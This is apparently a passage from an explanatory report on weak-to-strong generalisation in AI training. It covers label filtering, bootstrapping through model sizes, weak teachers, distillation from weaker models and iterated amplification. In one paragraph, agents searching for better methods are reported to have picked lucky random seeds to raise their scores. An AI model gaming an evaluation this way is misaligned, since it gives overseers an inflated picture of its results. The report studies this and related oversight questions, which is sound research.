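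Li and Cai show that a more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student, although accuracy is a sensible guide to choosing a supervisor. In the plane example, if the truth is (2, 0), a supervisor at (2, 3) has a squared error of 9 and one at (1, 0) has a squared error of 1. The student can't represent the vertical error, so it learns the truth exactly from the first supervisor but copies the second's error in full.

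#### Filtering the labels

Burns and colleagues concluded that plain fine-tuning leaves a substantial gap, but much of it now looks avoidable on tasks where someone can learn which weak labels to trust. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict whether an answer is right from the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes that answer. They train the network on a benchmark with known answers, apply it to a different benchmark, and keep only the labels it rates most likely to be right.

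On the multiple-choice questions, students trained on filtered labels did not differ significantly from those trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, did better in one and did worse in two. On competition maths, filtered labels from a 1.7B supervisor that solved only 4.3 per cent of AIME problems raised a 4B student's score from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for correct labels. Randomly chosen weak labels raised the score to 19.6 per cent, so the filter accounts for a small part of the gain. The filter worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so someone still has to supply correct answers for a similar kind of task.

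#### Predicting what people prefer

The worst results in 2023 came from predicting human preferences. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a 0.5B model to supervise a 4B one. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched for better methods. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the best method reached 0.97.

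That jump is large, but probably smaller than it looks. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them picking lucky random seeds. The best method also worked on maths and coding data, but another failed on coding, where the student's own judgement was weaker. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

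### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

In bootstrapping, the developer has a very weak model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, instead of having the weak model supervise a very strong one directly. Each step starts with a bigger pretrained student, whereas a cascade trains the same student throughout.

Burns and colleagues trained a chess student through two intermediate models, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, especially for the largest students. The improvement was small on language questions, and there was none on human preferences. They had expected this pattern, because chess was the only task where PGR dropped as the gap between the models grew.

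Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a longer test on chess puzzles with the Qwen3 family, starting from the 0.6B model. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each student found the best first move.

| Training labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Through the chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
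| Directly from an 8B model, filtered | | | 46.1 |
| Through the chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain improved the 14B student by one point without the filter and by four points with it, so small steps seem to help mainly when each new supervisor passes on few mistakes. The 14B student also learned more from the chain's 8B model than from an 8B model outside the chain, which suggests that the last supervisor's quality mattered as well as its size.

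The filtered chain beat training on the same number of correct labels by eight points, so correct labels weren't a true ceiling. To find out why, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles that the 14B student had received from the 0.6B supervisor, but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers. The student scored 43.6, about the same as before, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter had chosen. The filter favoured easier puzzles, although that alone didn't explain the gain for the larger students. PGR has the same problem, because its 100 per cent mark depends on how well the developer chose the examples with correct labels.

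### Weaker teachers that speed up training

A weak teacher can also speed up training without changing the student's final performance. In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (April 2026), Li, Chai and Heide trained student image models on correct labels as usual and added a distillation loss from a smaller, frozen teacher. They permanently turned that loss off once the student had matched or beaten the teacher on two consecutive validation checks.

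| Student and target | Teacher | Epochs without teacher | Epochs with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 65% accuracy on ImageNet | MobileNetV3-S, much weaker | 19 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, 65% accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet-18, which scores 70.7% | 19 | 4 |
| Object detector, score of 20 | Early checkpoint, score about 12.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Object detector, score of 20 | Middle checkpoint, score about 19.5 | 10 | 6 |
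| Object detector, score of 20 | Late checkpoint, score about 26.2 | 10 | 9 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The detector rows use checkpoints of a single teacher, so differences in design can't explain why the middle checkpoint worked best. Li, Chai and Heide suggest that a very weak teacher's probabilities are too vague to be informative, while a very strong teacher's are too sharp for the student to follow early on.

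"Weaker" here means weaker than the finished student. ResNet-18 scores 70.7 per cent, so it was more accurate than the student all the way to the 65 per cent target. Until then it was a stronger teacher close to the student's level, so the result looks like the first stage of a cascade. The student finished at 77.1 per cent with or without it. The speed-up was 4.75 times with one optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes) and 1.62 times with another.

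The stopping rule is useful for a cascade because it needs only the two models' scores. It suits a student that also learns from something other than its teacher, such as the correct labels here or RL in a language model. A student that learns only from its teacher may never overtake it, so the developer would also need to test whether the student has plateaued.

### What a more capable supervisor adds

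Replacing a weak supervisor with a strong one removes the main obstacle in weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong supervisor gives fewer wrong labels and can judge work that a weak one can't follow. But the student still has to produce outputs worth reinforcing and fit what it learns into its parameters.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed supervision errors by training Qwen3 students of different sizes on the same number of correct labels. The students still performed very differently.

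| Student | Multiple-choice score before training | After training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.6% | 61.9% |
| 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.8% |
| 4B | 72.0% | 80.6% |
| 8B | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| 14B | 79.4% | 87.0% |

Even with a perfect grader, the 0.6B student remained far below the 14B one. A teacher's more detailed feedback can do somewhat better than this, and longer training would help too, but the student's size probably accounts for most of the 25-point difference.

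### When no stronger teacher is left

The strongest model in the world has no stronger teacher. A developer whose best model trails a competitor's might distill from the competitor's model, but only until its own catches up. NVIDIA's refreshed teachers offer one way to continue, but they depend on extra reinforcement learning.

A weaker model can still be useful if it has learned something that the stronger one hasn't. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that plain distillation from a weaker model lowers the student to that model's level. It instead compares a model that has a skill with a weaker one that lacks it, and applies the difference to the student's own base model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* uses the difference between a smaller model before and after RL.

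Suppose RL raises a small model's probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers "Sydney" from 0.7 to 0.5 and leaves "Melbourne" at 0.1. A larger student already gives the three cities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training the student to copy the small model would lower its probability of "Canberra" to 0.4. If the developer instead multiplies the student's probabilities by the small model's changes (2, 0.71 and 1) and rescales them, "Canberra" rises to 0.79. RL on a small model takes less compute, so this could be a practical way to improve a model when no stronger teacher is available. However, it can transfer only what the small model can learn, and it would transfer bad changes as readily as good ones.

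#### Building a teacher out of the student

The other answer is to make a stronger supervisor from the student itself. A model that can search, use tools, think for longer or consult many copies of itself often does better than the same model answering at once. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano built a training scheme on this idea, called iterated distillation and amplification. Burns and colleagues cite his work as one of the sources of bootstrapping. The scheme works like this:

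1. Start with an assistant that answers questions about as well as a person can in a short time.
2. Amplify it. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the assistant, and combines the answers.
3. Distil the result. Train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly.
4. Return to step 2 with the new assistant.

In Christiano's version, a person remains in charge of each amplification step, because he wanted the assistant to become more capable while staying aligned with what people want. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) used a similar loop without the person. By searching ahead through possible games, it found better moves than its neural network did alone. It then trained the network to choose those moves without searching, which improved the next search.

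The rules of Go determine who has won, but many questions have no comparable way to check an answer. To see how much this matters, suppose a student answers 100 questions, each with two plausible answers. It is right 60 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 30. The amplified version runs 25 copies of the student on each question and either takes the majority answer or uses a reliable checker to find a correct one.

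| Questions | One attempt | Majority of 25 | Any of 25, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 that the student usually gets right | 60% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 30 that it usually gets wrong | 40% | 15% | Almost 100% |
| All 100 | 54% | 64% | Almost 100% |

If distillation copies the majority's answers perfectly and the developer repeats the procedure, the score settles at 70 per cent. The vote makes the student more likely to give the answer it already favoured, including on the 30 questions it usually gets wrong. Real copies do worse because their mistakes are correlated. With a checker, nearly every question becomes solvable, but a developer who has a checker could simply use RL.

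Breaking a question into parts can do more than voting, since a student may be able to answer ten easy questions whose combined answer it could not have guessed. This is the proposal's central claim and its most disputed one, because some tasks may not split into parts that separate copies can handle without seeing the whole. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the scheme in 2018 on algorithmic problems such as finding shortest paths, where a model learned without direct access to the answers. Those problems have known decompositions, so the test does not show whether the scheme would work on tasks such as designing an experiment. Supporters reply that a part can be large and the copies can split it again, so a person never has to find the whole decomposition at once.

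Errors may also build up from round to round. If each distillation spoils 2 per cent of the correct answers and nothing repairs them, a student that starts out perfect is right about 82 per cent of the time after ten rounds. Amplification can include cross-checking, which shrinks the errors as long as the copies catch mistakes faster than distillation adds them. The copies evidently didn't do this in Wu and colleagues' self-teaching rounds, since the model collapsed when it learned from itself a second time.

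Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the proposal, argued in 2018 that training can't guarantee an exact imitation of a person, so the copies may differ from the person in ways nobody notices, and a large group of them may behave much worse than any one of them. Christiano answered that the copies needn't be exact if they want people to be able to correct them, because they would then help find and fix their own flaws. Whether training reliably produces that disposition is still an open question, and a developer who uses the loop only to raise benchmark scores wouldn't find out.

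Longer reasoning is probably the most practical form of amplification for a cascade, and it greatly improved a 4B model's scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* gives some evidence for search as well. The researchers arranged a weak model's attempts in a tree and searched it for the best combination of steps. Training on the resulting data produced a stronger student than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did.

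Copies of a student all lack the same facts, so discussion between them won't produce a date that none of them has stored, but a tool such as a search engine can. Distilling the answer back into the student is again limited by how much it can store, so it may be better to train the student to use the search engine than to store the facts.
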